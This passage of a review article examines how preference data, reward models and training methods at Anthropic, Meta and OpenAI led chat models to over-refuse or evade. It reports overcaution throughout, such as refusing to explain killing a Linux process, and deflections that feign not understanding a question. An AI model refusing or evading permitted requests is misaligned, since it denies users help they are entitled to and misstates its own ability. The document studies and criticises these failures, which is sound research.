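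A perfect detector could also find nearly equal rates of refusal among chosen and rejected answers. If one answer refuses and the other complies in each of the 9% of pairs that involve a violent or illegal request, a 14-point effect means that the refusal wins about 57% of these pairs and loses 43%. Refusals would then be more common among chosen answers by 14% of 9%, or about 1.3 percentage points. The broader feature, for apologies and refusals that replace substance, works in the opposite direction. Its 3-point effect in 26% of pairs would make refusals about 0.8 points more common among rejected answers. The two effects nearly cancel, leaving a difference of about half a point.

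The two results therefore do not conflict. An overall refusal rate combines harmful requests, where raters favoured refusing, with harmless ones, where they disliked evasion. Pairs in which both answers refuse, or neither does, affect the rates for preferred and rejected answers equally, which further shrinks the difference between them. Equal rates thus do not show that raters were indifferent to refusal.

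Oprea and Bâra's reward models fit this reading, although the doubt about detection applies here too. Adding the refusal indicator to their best text-only model raised the share of pairs it ranked correctly from 72% to 74%, the smallest gain from any of the four measures they tested. Adding a toxicity score raised it to 78%, and adding all four measures raised it to 83%. Oprea and Bâra attribute the combined gain to interactions between features that have little effect alone.

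### Refusals in public training data

Von Recum and colleagues classified 8,650 refusals from chat logs and instruction collections. Although their study's title mentions RLHF datasets, the sources they list don't record a chosen and a rejected answer. More than half of the refusals, 4,894, came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of conversations between the public and various chatbots. Another 1,315 came from OpenOrca and 1,182 from Natural Instructions, two large sets of tasks with answers, and 884 came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. These refusals can serve as SFT examples, but they don't show whether raters would have approved of them.

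The counts also don't measure how common refusals are. The researchers started with known refusals and repeatedly searched for similar texts, so they were more likely to find refusals like those they already had. They found none about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also note that the makers of some public datasets had removed refusals so they could train models that refuse less than commercial ones.

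The refusals were difficult to sort by reason. When four people independently labelled 501 of them, all four agreed on a single category in 27% of cases, and in about 10% they used four or more different categories between them. The researchers had picked this sample for its variety, so it probably exaggerates the difficulty. Still, many chatbots had declined in one short sentence without giving a reason, so the annotators had to guess it from the request, and a model trained to imitate such answers has no stated reason to learn from either.

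### When raters disagree

Most preference datasets omit individual raters' judgements, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained them for two datasets in *Diverging Preferences*. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. Setting aside cases where everyone was nearly indifferent, the researchers found that raters preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

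They then read samples of these disagreements to find the causes. Length was the most common cause, and refusal was a less common one. In MultiPref, 5% of the sampled disagreements involved an answer and a refusal, and 20% involved two refusals. In HelpSteer2, the figures were 4% and zero. The samples were small, so these percentages are rough. If they held across all of MultiPref, annotators would disagree about whether to refuse in about 2% of pairs and about how to refuse in about 8%. MultiPref may have more disagreements over refusals because it includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

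One MultiPref user asked what concepts to include in a video game about overthrowing the US government. One model declined, while the other called the question fascinating and began to discuss politics and psychology. Annotators can disagree about these responses without having misread anything, since they may differ on how seriously to take a fictional coup.

Reward models represent such splits poorly. The gap between two answers' rewards should be smaller when annotators disagree than when they nearly all prefer the same answer. Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct and tested whether small gaps identified the pairs on which annotators disagreed. The models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using every individual vote instead of the majority's choice did not help. Reward models that predicted a range of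 opinion for each answer scored 0.58 to 0.65, which is still far from reliable.

These results cover all kinds of disagreement, not just disagreement about refusal. If they hold for refusal too, a reward model may favour a refusal as strongly when barely half the raters wanted it as when nearly all of them did.

Developers increasingly use language models as judges in place of human raters. Zhang and colleagues examined how such a judge handled MultiPref pairs on which people had disagreed, using the prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. When one answer complied and the other refused, the judge chose compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%, and called the rest ties. When both refused, an answer that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time against one that did not. An answer that plainly stated that the model could not comply lost 71% of the time. Training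 on such verdicts would probably produce a model that refuses less often and, when it does refuse, refers people to professionals more often. A judge given a detailed safety policy might choose differently.

The same leaning appeared in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to real user requests. The researchers used one of their reward models to find the 50 prompts most likely to divide people. In 21 of these, the answers differed in whether they complied, and the judge preferred the complying answer every time.

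### How users rate different refusals

A comparison dataset records choices between whatever answers the models produced, but an experiment can hold the request constant and change only the style of the reply. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Let Them Down Easy!*, where 480 people in the United States each rated eight answers, for a total of 3,840 ratings.

Participants saw a neutrally worded query together with a reason for asking it. Someone requesting classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend a particular group. GPT-4o had written five replies to each query:

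- a direct refusal, with no elaboration;
- a refusal with an explanation;
- a redirection, which declined but offered related information;
- partial compliance, which gave general information without usable detail and never mentioned that anything was missing;
- full compliance.

Each participant saw each of the four refusal styles once, giving 480 ratings per style, and saw full answers the rest of the time. They rated qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration on seven-point scales.

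Participants rated full compliance highest, whether their reason for asking was harmless or malicious. All four refusal styles lowered positive ratings. Direct refusal lowered them the most, and partial compliance lowered them less than half as much. Explanations and redirections fell in between, and explanations rated slightly better than redirections, especially on transparency. How well the reply matched the participant's expectations explained the most variation in ratings, and motive explained almost none. People playing a malicious role reacted more negatively to refusal than people with a harmless reason.

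What Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance is close to deflection, since the reply is deliberately vague and never openly declines. Participants preferred it to open refusals but liked it less than direct answers. This is consistent with HH-RLHF, where deflection lowered the predicted win rate by 14 points compared with a direct answer. Some participants may not have realised that the reply was withholding anything, in which case their satisfaction is a poor guide to whether it served them.

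The design has other weaknesses, some of which the researchers acknowledge. Participants acted out motives that Zheng and colleagues had assigned them, and nobody could check whether they stayed in role. The queries were mild, such as how to make fire without matches, so the results may not extend to plainly dangerous requests. Each conversation ended after one reply, before a user could discover that a vague answer was no use.

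### How reward models rate the same styles

Zheng and colleagues gave the five kinds of reply to five open reward models and to GPT-4o as a judge. They used their own queries and 440 more from CASE-Bench, a set of requests that look harmful but can be harmless in context. Because reward models use different scales, the researchers standardised the scores within each one.

Unlike the participants, most of the reward models responded to the stated motive. On the researchers' own queries, a malicious motive moved the highest scores from full compliance towards direct and explained refusals. On CASE-Bench, two reward models ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower. Two developers who train the same chatbot on the same prompts could therefore make it refuse more in one case and less in the other, just by choosing different reward models.

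Of the refusal styles, participants liked partial compliance most and direct refusal least. The reward models often ranked partial compliance last among those styles, and several ranked direct refusal first when the user's motive was malicious. Zheng and colleagues also found that nine chatbots seldom used partial compliance, and they suggest that reward models are part of the reason. This is a conjecture, because they did not train a chatbot with any of these reward models. A developer might also have good reason to follow the reward models' rankings, since a user who is openly refused at least knows to look elsewhere.

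### Repeated refusals

Occasional refusals may bother regular chatbot users less than frequent ones. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested this with 599 participants, who each evaluated 18 responses to general-knowledge questions. In one group, the system never refused. In the other four, it refused either rarely or often, with or without an explanation. The other responses were correct answers and plausible false ones, which the researchers produced with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

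Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false answers, and least with refusals. They rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so failure to notice errors can't fully explain why false answers satisfied them more than refusals. Explaining refusals made them more satisfying when they were rare but not when they were frequent. Even when refusals were rare and explained, average satisfaction was slightly lower than in the group whose system never refused. Participants also did not consider a system's other answers more accurate when it sometimes refused.

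This experiment tested only capability abstention, in which the system said it was unable to answer and any explanation cited missing or conflicting information. Nahar and colleagues also excluded polarising subjects such as politics and religion. Their results therefore do not show how people react when a model declines for safety reasons or avoids a subject, although they cite earlier work by Pasch that found a substantial penalty for refusals on ethical grounds. The results do show that satisfaction ratings can favour a false answer over an admission that the system cannot answer, which is a problem for any developer who trains on such ratings.

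### From preferences to a trained model

None of these studies trained a chatbot on the judgements it examined. The formula for the odds of refusing can predict the effect of such training, but only if one set of preferences applies to every prompt and training reaches its optimum. The 31-point effect on Chatbot Arena means that refusals win about 34.5% of comparisons. If β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 0.1, training on these preferences would divide the odds of refusing by about 600. A model that refused 90% of such requests would end up refusing 1.5%. In HH-RLHF, refusals of violent or illegal requests win about 57% of the time. With the same β, this would multiply the odds of refusing by about 17 and raise the refusal rate from, for example, 50% to 94%.

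These predictions are fragile because they depend on which similarities between prompts the reward model has learned to use, even when the raters' choices are the same. If a reward model learned from equal numbers of pairs from the two datasets and could not tell them apart, refusals would win about 46% of the time. The model that refused half of such requests would then refuse about 15% of them. If the reward model could distinguish Arena's fiction requests from Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, the chatbot might learn to refuse one kind and fulfil the other.

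Movva and colleagues cite an earlier finding that RLHF on Arena data harms safety, which is consistent with the direction of the votes. To learn how large such a change is, researchers have to train the model and measure its refusals before and after.

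## Anthropic's 2022 training runs and the evasive assistant

Anthropic's researchers reported that the assistant they trained in 2022 on the HH-RLHF comparisons learned to avoid subjects. This is the clearest published case of RLHF on human comparisons causing this problem. Later that year, the company changed the training and produced a model that seldom avoided subjects.

### The same reply to every sensitive question

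Partway through the project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. If a user expressed any displeasure, the model recommended therapy and professional help. This made the models much less useful. The researchers reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

The researchers gave the finished model 40 sensitive questions from an earlier study called PALMS. For each question they drew 17 answers, ranked them with their reward model and printed the middle one. Nine of the 40 printed answers begin "I'm sorry, I don't understand the question", including one to a user who no longer wants to live and one to a user whose aunt ties them to a radiator. The model answered far more complicated questions elsewhere, so these replies are probably deflections that look like an inability to answer. In all, 14 of the 40 answers contain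 nothing that the user asked for, and a few others decline in part.

The model's avoidance seems to have depended more on the subject than on the risk of answering. It claimed to have no insight into why prisons are "full of Black and Brown people", but it recommended oregano and clove oil for a kidney infection, which normally needs antibiotics. These answers suggest that the model avoided particular topics, but they can't establish it because only one answer to each question was printed.

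### Why a canned reply scored well

Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. Replying "I can't answer that" to a hostile prompt is probably enough to earn a very good score. The model only has to recognise that the request is harmful, which is easier than learning to answer every kind of ordinary request well.

Their reward model's scores fit this explanation. During training, the chat model's answers to hostile prompts scored near the top of the range for answers in the original comparisons, but its answers to ordinary requests scored well within that range and still had room to improve.

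The penalty for moving away from the starting model did little to prevent this. Anthropic set β, the weight of that penalty, to 0.001, and its researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary. With β that small, the formula for the odds of refusing implies that training to the optimum would multiply those odds by more than 10¹⁷, even if raters chose a refusal in only 51% of comparisons. Real training stops far short of that optimum, but with almost no penalty the result depends heavily on how long training runs and which behaviours the model learns first.

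More comparisons of the same kind would not have solved the problem, because if a flat refusal counts as the least harmful answer, a model learns it quickly and can hardly improve on it. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it.

The way Anthropic collected its red-teaming data made it difficult for the models to learn sophisticated replies to harmful requests. Anthropic wanted to find out how far a determined user could push the models, so each conversation continued from the answer that the red-teamer had marked as more harmful. Conversations therefore kept moving in a harmful direction, and after the first exchange the data contained no examples of such replies. The researchers concluded that the models could learn from the data what not to do, but not what to do instead.

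The raters' criterion probably contributed too. A curt refusal and a thoughtful one are about equally harmless, so a rater who considers only harm has little reason to prefer the thoughtful one. Because Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences, the remaining comparisons probably rarely rewarded a thoughtful refusal over a curt one. This could explain why models became evasive even though HH-RLHF raters generally disliked deflection, as Movva and colleagues later found.

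Anthropic had also tried asking raters to provoke harmful answers but pick the least harmful one. Some raters found this confusing and made mistakes.

The researchers partly remedied the problem by using a larger share of ordinary requests during reinforcement learning. In their experience, changing the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness could produce a model that was extremely avoidant on sensitive topics or one that almost always engaged. They judged this by reading answers and did not measure refusal at each setting. Still, it suggests the developer's choice of balance had a large effect on avoidance, even with the same training method.

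Anthropic's reward models could also produce evasion without reinforcement learning. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) tested models that used rejection sampling, in which the system draws several answers and shows the user the one the reward model scores highest. These models were especially hard to provoke into harmful answers, and the researchers had the impression that they tended to avoid harm by being evasive.

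Rejection sampling can only select answers that the model already gives some of the time, but it can still make evasion much more frequent. Suppose a model evades a question 10% of the time and the reward model always scores evasive answers highest. If the system draws 16 answers, the number Bai and colleagues used most often, the user will see an evasive one about 81% of the time.

### Training on one kind of comparison

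To measure the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on different mixtures of the two datasets. The mixtures ranged from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of ten percentage points, and each had 42,000 comparisons. They did this with models of several sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and measured how often each model's ranking matched the raters' choice on comparisons left out of training.

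Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons or only on harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance on the other kind. Those trained only on harmlessness tended to favour the less helpful answer to an ordinary request, while those trained only on helpfulness tended to favour the more harmful answer to a hostile request.

Reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons could learn both preferences, and larger models were less sensitive to the exact mixture. Giving each harmlessness comparison ten times the weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model but only 1.5% in the largest. The researchers suggest that a reward model may first identify the kind of prompt and then apply the matching standard.

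A reward model trained on both kinds could reward evasion on hostile prompts but penalise an honest admission of ignorance on an ordinary one. In one of their test questions, a user asked how US presidential elections work, and the model scored a subtly inaccurate explanation far above an answer that began "I'm sorry but I don't know".

Training against a reward model that ranks both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons well can still produce an evasive chatbot if the harmlessness score rises much faster than the helpfulness score.

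### Constitutional AI

In December 2022 Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The method kept human comparisons for helpfulness but replaced human labels for harmlessness with a language model's judgments of which answers were less harmful. One stated aim was to eliminate evasive answers.

The training began with a supervised stage. A model trained only to be helpful answered a hostile prompt, criticised its own answer according to a written principle, and rewrote it. It did this four times for each of about 183,000 prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers and on helpful answers to ordinary requests.

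In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers to hostile prompts. A separate feedback model judged each pair by a principle chosen at random from a list of 16, which the researchers called a "constitution". They then trained a reward model on these judgements and about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. None of the 16 principles for this stage mentions evasiveness, but three include helpfulness as a criterion and three discourage answers that are preachy, accusatory or condescending.

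The researchers report that the constitutional model was "virtually never evasive". They compared it with a new RLHF model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. When a user asked about the best career path for a woman, the RLHF model said it was "unable to provide responses to this", while the constitutional model discussed careers. The RLHF model also declined to explain why prisons hold so many Black and Brown people, while the constitutional model described racial bias in the justice system.

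Both models refused to explain how to shoplift. The RLHF model replied only "I'm sorry. I won't respond", while the constitutional model explained why stealing is wrong and suggested assistance programmes. A "non-evasive" model can therefore still refuse. The new training seems to have reduced over-refusal, and it made the remaining refusals more informative.

With too much training, constitutional models became harsh towards users who sent hostile prompts, or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

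### Why the harmlessness ratings fell

Anthropic compared its models with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Testers talked to two models at once and chose the better answer at each turn, and the ratings summarised how often each model won. A gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one.

The RLHF model's harmlessness rating fell late in training, although the training was meant to make it more harmless. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues attribute this to their new instruction that testers choose the more thoughtful and transparent answer over the more evasive one when both were similarly harmless. A model that became more evasive would therefore lose more comparisons, even if its answers became no more harmful.

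A second measure supports this explanation. The researchers used a language model trained to predict how harmful people would judge a conversation to be, on a scale from 0 to 4. By this score, the RLHF model became steadily less harmful during training. A model trained only for helpfulness also fell in rating, but its predicted harm rose, probably because it became more willing to help with dangerous tasks.

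The new instruction applied only to these tests. The comparisons used to train the RLHF model came from the earlier period, when Anthropic had asked raters to consider only harm. The researchers believe the earlier instruction probably produced a lot of data favouring evasiveness. In the introduction, they state more definitely that raters rewarded evasive responses to harmful prompts. They add in a footnote that asking raters for the more harmful answer may also have contributed. They did not test either explanation by collecting new comparisons under different instructions.

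The ratings are also hard to compare with those from April because Anthropic changed the testers as well as their instructions, replacing workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork with workers from Surge AI.

### What the comparison can establish

The best evidence that the human harmlessness labels taught evasion comes from two RLHF models in the December paper. Both started from a base model and used the same prompts and training settings, but only one had a reward model trained on harmlessness comparisons. That one became evasive, while the other, trained only for helpfulness, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. RLHF can therefore teach avoidance but does not always do so, since both models were trained with it.

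It is less clear why the constitutional model was different. A language model had replaced the human raters, but it also followed written principles that covered more than harmlessness. The supervised stage had also trained the starting model on rewritten answers that were rarely evasive, so reinforcement learning had less evasion to reinforce. That starting model wrote the pairs of answers that the feedback model compared, so few pairs are likely to have included both an evasive answer and an engaged one.

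The labels also changed from all-or-nothing human choices to probabilities from the feedback model. In one version, where the feedback model reasoned before choosing, the researchers kept these probabilities between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this limits the reward gap in any one comparison to about 0.4. The researchers found that without such a limit, the chat model learned to give more extreme responses.

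These changes make it impossible to say whether the feedback model was a better judge than people. In a fairer test, people would have judged the same pairs under the new instruction, and a chatbot would then have been trained on their choices from the same starting model.

Neither paper reports how often its models were evasive, so the evidence is mainly example answers and the researchers' interpretation of the ratings. Of the two RLHF models trained on human labels, the April one answered the question about careers for women at length, while the December one refused it, even though their harmlessness comparisons came from the same period. The two had different starting models and training prompts, and just over half of the December prompts were hostile. A single answer from each model is weak evidence, but it suggests that similar human labels can produce different behaviour.

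A later Anthropic experiment separated some of these causes. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained three chat models from the same starting model and on the same prompts, but with a different reward model for each. The first reward model used no human labels and learned from about 98,000 language-model judgements of which answer was best for humanity. The second learned from the same judgements plus an equal number of human helpfulness comparisons. The third used the standard constitutional method, learning from the human helpfulness comparisons and AI judgements of harmlessness.

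The chat model trained without helpfulness comparisons performed best after about 250 steps and then became somewhat evasive. When a user asked how to protect something essential to survival, it said it was not designed to give advice on this and recommended human experts. The model whose reward model also learned from helpfulness comparisons did not have this problem. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the missing helpfulness data was the main reason, although adding the data also doubled the number of comparisons.

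Replacing human raters with a language model is therefore not enough to prevent evasion. The supervised rewriting stage may not be needed to prevent evasion, since all three models skipped it and only one became noticeably evasive. However, all three started from a model already partly trained for helpfulness, which may have kept the other two from becoming evasive. Kundu and colleagues also judged evasiveness from example answers and ratings, and did not report a refusal rate.

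## How developers changed their training to reduce unneeded refusals

In 2023 Meta measured how often the chat version of Llama 2, which it released for anyone to download, refused harmless requests. Anthropic's 2022 papers had left out this measurement. Touvron and colleagues (2023) found in *Llama 2* that the model refused more harmless requests as they added safety data, and that the measured rate depended heavily on the prompts they tested.

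### Llama 2's two reward models

Like Anthropic, Meta collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and safety. For the safety set, raters wrote prompts they expected to provoke an unsafe answer, then chose the safer of two answers under written guidelines. Under these guidelines, a good answer would deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks and add further information where possible, so a flat refusal was not ideal.

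Anthropic had trained one reward model on comparisons for both helpfulness and safety. Meta trained a separate model for each, to avoid a trade-off between the two within a single model. During reinforcement learning, Meta used an answer's safety score if it had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer or if that score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score.

Two of Meta's published examples show how much the tag matters. An explanation of how Ponzi schemes work scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. Before some rescaling, its reward would be 0.98 on an untagged prompt but only 0.21 on a tagged one. A refusal to help a car dealer cheat customers scored 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness. On a tagged prompt, its reward would be 0.95, with no reduction for being unhelpful. If Meta tagged a harmless prompt by mistake, the model could learn to refuse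 it too.

Touvron and colleagues trained six models to measure the effect of safety data. Each model had the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, but the number of safety examples ranged from none to about 100,000. The researchers describe this as varying the data in the RLHF stage, but they also say they followed their supervised recipe and fine-tuned the base model for two passes through the data. The experiment therefore seems to show the effect of safety data but not what reinforcement learning adds.

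More safety data made answers to hostile prompts much safer, while the average helpfulness score stayed the same. False refusals on the ordinary prompts in the helpfulness test rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight. Meta also assembled 210 borderline prompts that look dangerous but are harmless, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet. The false refusal rate on these prompts rose from 15% to 27%, or about 25 more refusals. Models trained with little or no safety data already refused about 15% of them, so some of these refusals probably had a cause other than the safety data.

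One series of answers suggests how a safety reward model can encourage over-refusal. When asked what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like, the model trained without safety data wrongly described a spicy Thai dish. The model trained with all the safety data declined to comment and warned the user against sexual activity with a pan. The safety reward model gave the first answer 0.53 and the second 0.92. The helpfulness reward model gave them 0.18 and 0.07, but its score would not have counted on a tagged prompt.

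Meta found that context distillation, which Anthropic had also used, was another cause of false refusals when applied to harmless prompts. This step trained the model to answer as if an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" came before the prompt. When a user asked why people assumed the user liked fried chicken, the model avoided the question and warned against racial stereotypes. Meta therefore limited the step to hostile prompts, and used an answer written under the instruction only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original answer.

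### Killing a Linux process

Despite these precautions, Llama 2 gained a reputation for refusing too much. In Lambert's Linux example, a user asks how to kill a process, which means stopping a running program. The model replies that it cannot explain how to "harm or destroy Linux processes or any other living being", then suggests several tools for managing processes, including the `kill` command. Later in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 apologised to a user who wanted to kill all Python processes on a server and declined to recommend harming the processes.

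Lambert accepts that RLHF was central to how these models learned to tell safe requests from unsafe ones, but blames the failures on data guidelines, system prompts and filters rather than on RLHF itself. Lambert also notes that a finished model can differ from what its developers intended. Consistent with the point about system prompts, Meta's human evaluations of Llama 2 used a system prompt with instructions to avoid harmful, unethical, dangerous or illegal content. Lambert prefers to fix the problem by changing the training data.

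The opposing view is that the usual way of collecting preferences causes unneeded refusals. Raters who gather safety comparisons are trying to provoke the model, so a word like "kill" appears mostly in requests that deserve a refusal. As a result, refusals win most of the comparisons they appear in. The data therefore contain little that would train a reward model to score a refusal lower when the user is asking how to kill a Linux process.

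For *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI asked annotators to rate four answers to each prompt from 1 to 7. The prompts included both harmless and unsafe requests. The annotators had detailed guidelines and several months of practice with similar work, but the first chat model trained on their ratings refused every harmless prompt in the test set.

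The researchers traced the failure to a gap in the data. Only a third of the harmless prompts had an example of a low-rated refusal, and across the dataset highly rated refusals outnumbered low-rated ones by three to one. The safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training data, but this imbalance was enough to cause the failure. The researchers then replaced one imperfect answer to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50, and the next model no longer refused everything.

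This partly supports Lambert, because the researchers fixed the model by changing its data and kept using RLHF. But the problem also came partly from using comparisons to convey a policy. The annotators already had careful guidelines, which influenced the model only through the answers they happened to rate. A policy against refusing harmless requests can have no effect if such a refusal loses in hardly any of the comparisons.

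The failed run also fits the hypothesis that a stock refusal is easier to learn than a good answer. On harmless prompts, the faulty reward model gave refusals almost the same average score as helpful answers. The formula for the odds of refusing predicts no change when scores are equal, yet the model came to refuse every time. Alternatively, small score differences on individual prompts may have favoured refusal, and a weak penalty may have magnified them.

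### Rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues' main proposal was to put the rules directly into the reward instead of relying on annotators' ratings to convey them. They wrote an example policy for erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and assigned each kind of request one of three responses. Under this policy, the model should comply with harmless requests, such as summarising a historical event that involved hatred. It should refuse softly when a user wants to self-harm, acknowledging the person's feelings while declining to provide a method. It should refuse firmly when a user asks for help with a crime, with a short apology and no lecture.

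The researchers then broke these responses into simple statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as that it contains an apology, that it refuses, or that it criticises the user. A language model acting as a grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward for answer y to prompt x is:

R(x, y) = R₀(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + wₙφₙ(x, y)

R₀ is the score from a reward model trained only on human comparisons of helpfulness. Each φ is a probability based on the grader's judgements, and each w is the weight of the corresponding φ.

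To set the weights, the researchers generated answers whose correct ranking follows from the policy. For a request that calls for a firm refusal, a model wrote one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the forbidden content. The researchers then fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked such answers correctly as often as possible. The fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because each type of response has only about 20 weights. The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand and used them to improve the grader's instructions.

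The rules add directly to the reward gap in the formula for the odds of refusing. If they subtract 1 from the reward of any refusal to a harmless prompt, and β is 0.1, the odds of refusing such a prompt at the optimum fall by a factor of about 22,000. The penalty applies every time the model refuses a harmless prompt during training, whether or not an annotator has ever seen such a refusal.

Mu and colleagues compared three models of roughly GPT-4's size: one trained only for helpfulness, one also trained on the corrected human safety labels, and one trained with the rules. The table shows their results converted to error rates.

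| Safety training | Over-refusal, researchers' labels | Over-refusal, XSTest | Unsafe answers, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 0.5% | 30.7% |
| Human labels | 15.3% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| Rule-based rewards | 3.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

Members of the research team labelled the answers for the first column of results without knowing which model had written them. The XSTest column covers the 198 safe prompts that fell within OpenAI's example policy. WildChat is a collection of real chatbot conversations, from which a moderation model picked 790 unsafe prompts.

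The model trained with the rules avoided most of the over-refusal seen in the model trained on human labels, but it also gave more unsafe answers.

XSTest also seems to understate the problem. The team's own labels covered 283 harmless prompts, apparently including the 198 from XSTest. If the model trained on human labels refused 15.3% of the whole set but only 4.5% of the XSTest prompts, it must have refused about 40% of the rest. The remaining prompts came from real conversations that the moderation model had flagged as unsafe but the researchers judged harmless.

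The two models also learned from different supervised examples, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of using written rules instead of human judgement. A closer test kept the reward model trained on human labels and added the rules to it, which reduced over-refusal in a smaller chat model by 16 percentage points. Developers can therefore keep human safety labels in the training as long as another part of the reward penalises needless refusals.

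The method depends on a capable grader. The smallest grader judged only 44% of the statements correctly and the largest 94%, and over-refusal fell as graders improved. Training on a higher proportion of requests that called for firm refusal made the model safer but increased over-refusal. The balance of prompts had a similar effect in Anthropic's 2022 training. The automated tests used the same kind of true-or-false statements as the training, so a systematic mistake by the grader could affect both, but the researchers' own labels gave similar results.

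### Safe-completions

Rule-based rewards still start from a decision about whether the model should comply with a request or refuse it. In 2025 OpenAI replaced that decision for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness of deciding this way with two requests to o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Both asked for the same electrical details for igniting a firework compound from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise, but said only that it could not help with the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

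Safe-completion training concentrates on what the answer contains. In the supervised stage, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives. In the reinforcement stage, two reward models score each answer between 0 and 1, and the algorithm multiplies their scores:

reward = helpfulness × safety

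The safety score measures how well the answer follows OpenAI's content policy, with lower scores for more serious violations. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a safe alternative or a well-explained refusal.

Suppose a user asks a question that the model can safely answer only in general terms. A detailed answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. Under Meta's rule for tagged prompts, which counted only safety, the refusal and the general answer would have received the same reward.

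OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour at the same time. Previously, its models were supposed to refuse any request that sought, or closely resembled a request for, advice on wrongdoing. Under the new policy, an answer is unsafe if it would make causing harm materially easier, so a model may outline well-known methods of car theft. If a user states a clear intention to do harm, however, the model should refuse to give even general information.

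For a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Another model rated the helpfulness of each safe answer from 1 (including flat refusals) to 4 (a full answer). Safe-completion training raised the average by more than one point on malicious prompts, but only slightly on harmless prompts and ambiguous ones that could serve good or bad purposes. Safety improved on the ambiguous prompts and stayed similar on the others.

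Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy also compared the two models on 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's.

The study reports no refusal rates, and helpfulness can rise even if the model refuses just as often. A refusal with concrete alternatives can score 3 on the helpfulness scale, so much of the gain on malicious prompts probably came from better refusals. The new training can even produce a refusal where the old training did not. When asked the engineering version of the firework question, GPT-5 declined to give the details that o3 had supplied, and offered safety standards and a checklist for suppliers. Over-refusal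 would show up mainly on harmless prompts, where the gain in helpfulness was small.

The researchers also averaged helpfulness over safe answers only. If the refusal-trained model's fullest answers to ambiguous prompts were unsafe, the average omits them and understates how helpful users would have found the model.

GPT-5 also outperformed o3 on both safety and helpfulness, but the two models differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so comparing them cannot show how much the new safety training contributed. The smaller pair of models gives better evidence, although OpenAI changed both the supervised examples and the reward between them.

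### Written policies in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish documents about how their models should behave, and both companies treat needless refusal as a fault. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to refuse reasonable requests because of unlikely harms or add unnecessary warnings and moral lectures. On contested political questions, Claude should offer balanced information and withhold its opinions by default, but it should state plainly what the evidence clearly shows. In its Model Spec, OpenAI likewise asks its models to discuss sensitive and controversial subjects and to represent the significant viewpoints on them fairly.

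Under either policy, the developer intends the model to set out the arguments about abortion without giving a verdict, rather than decline to discuss the topic. These documents state the developers' aims, so they are useful for deciding what counts as over-refusal but don't show how often it happens.

### System cards and filters

Developers publish some evidence about unneeded refusals in system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* describes tests on single questions that include both clear violations of its usage policy and benign requests on sensitive subjects. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, two other models from 2025. Opus 4.5's refusals mostly concerned chemical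 weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

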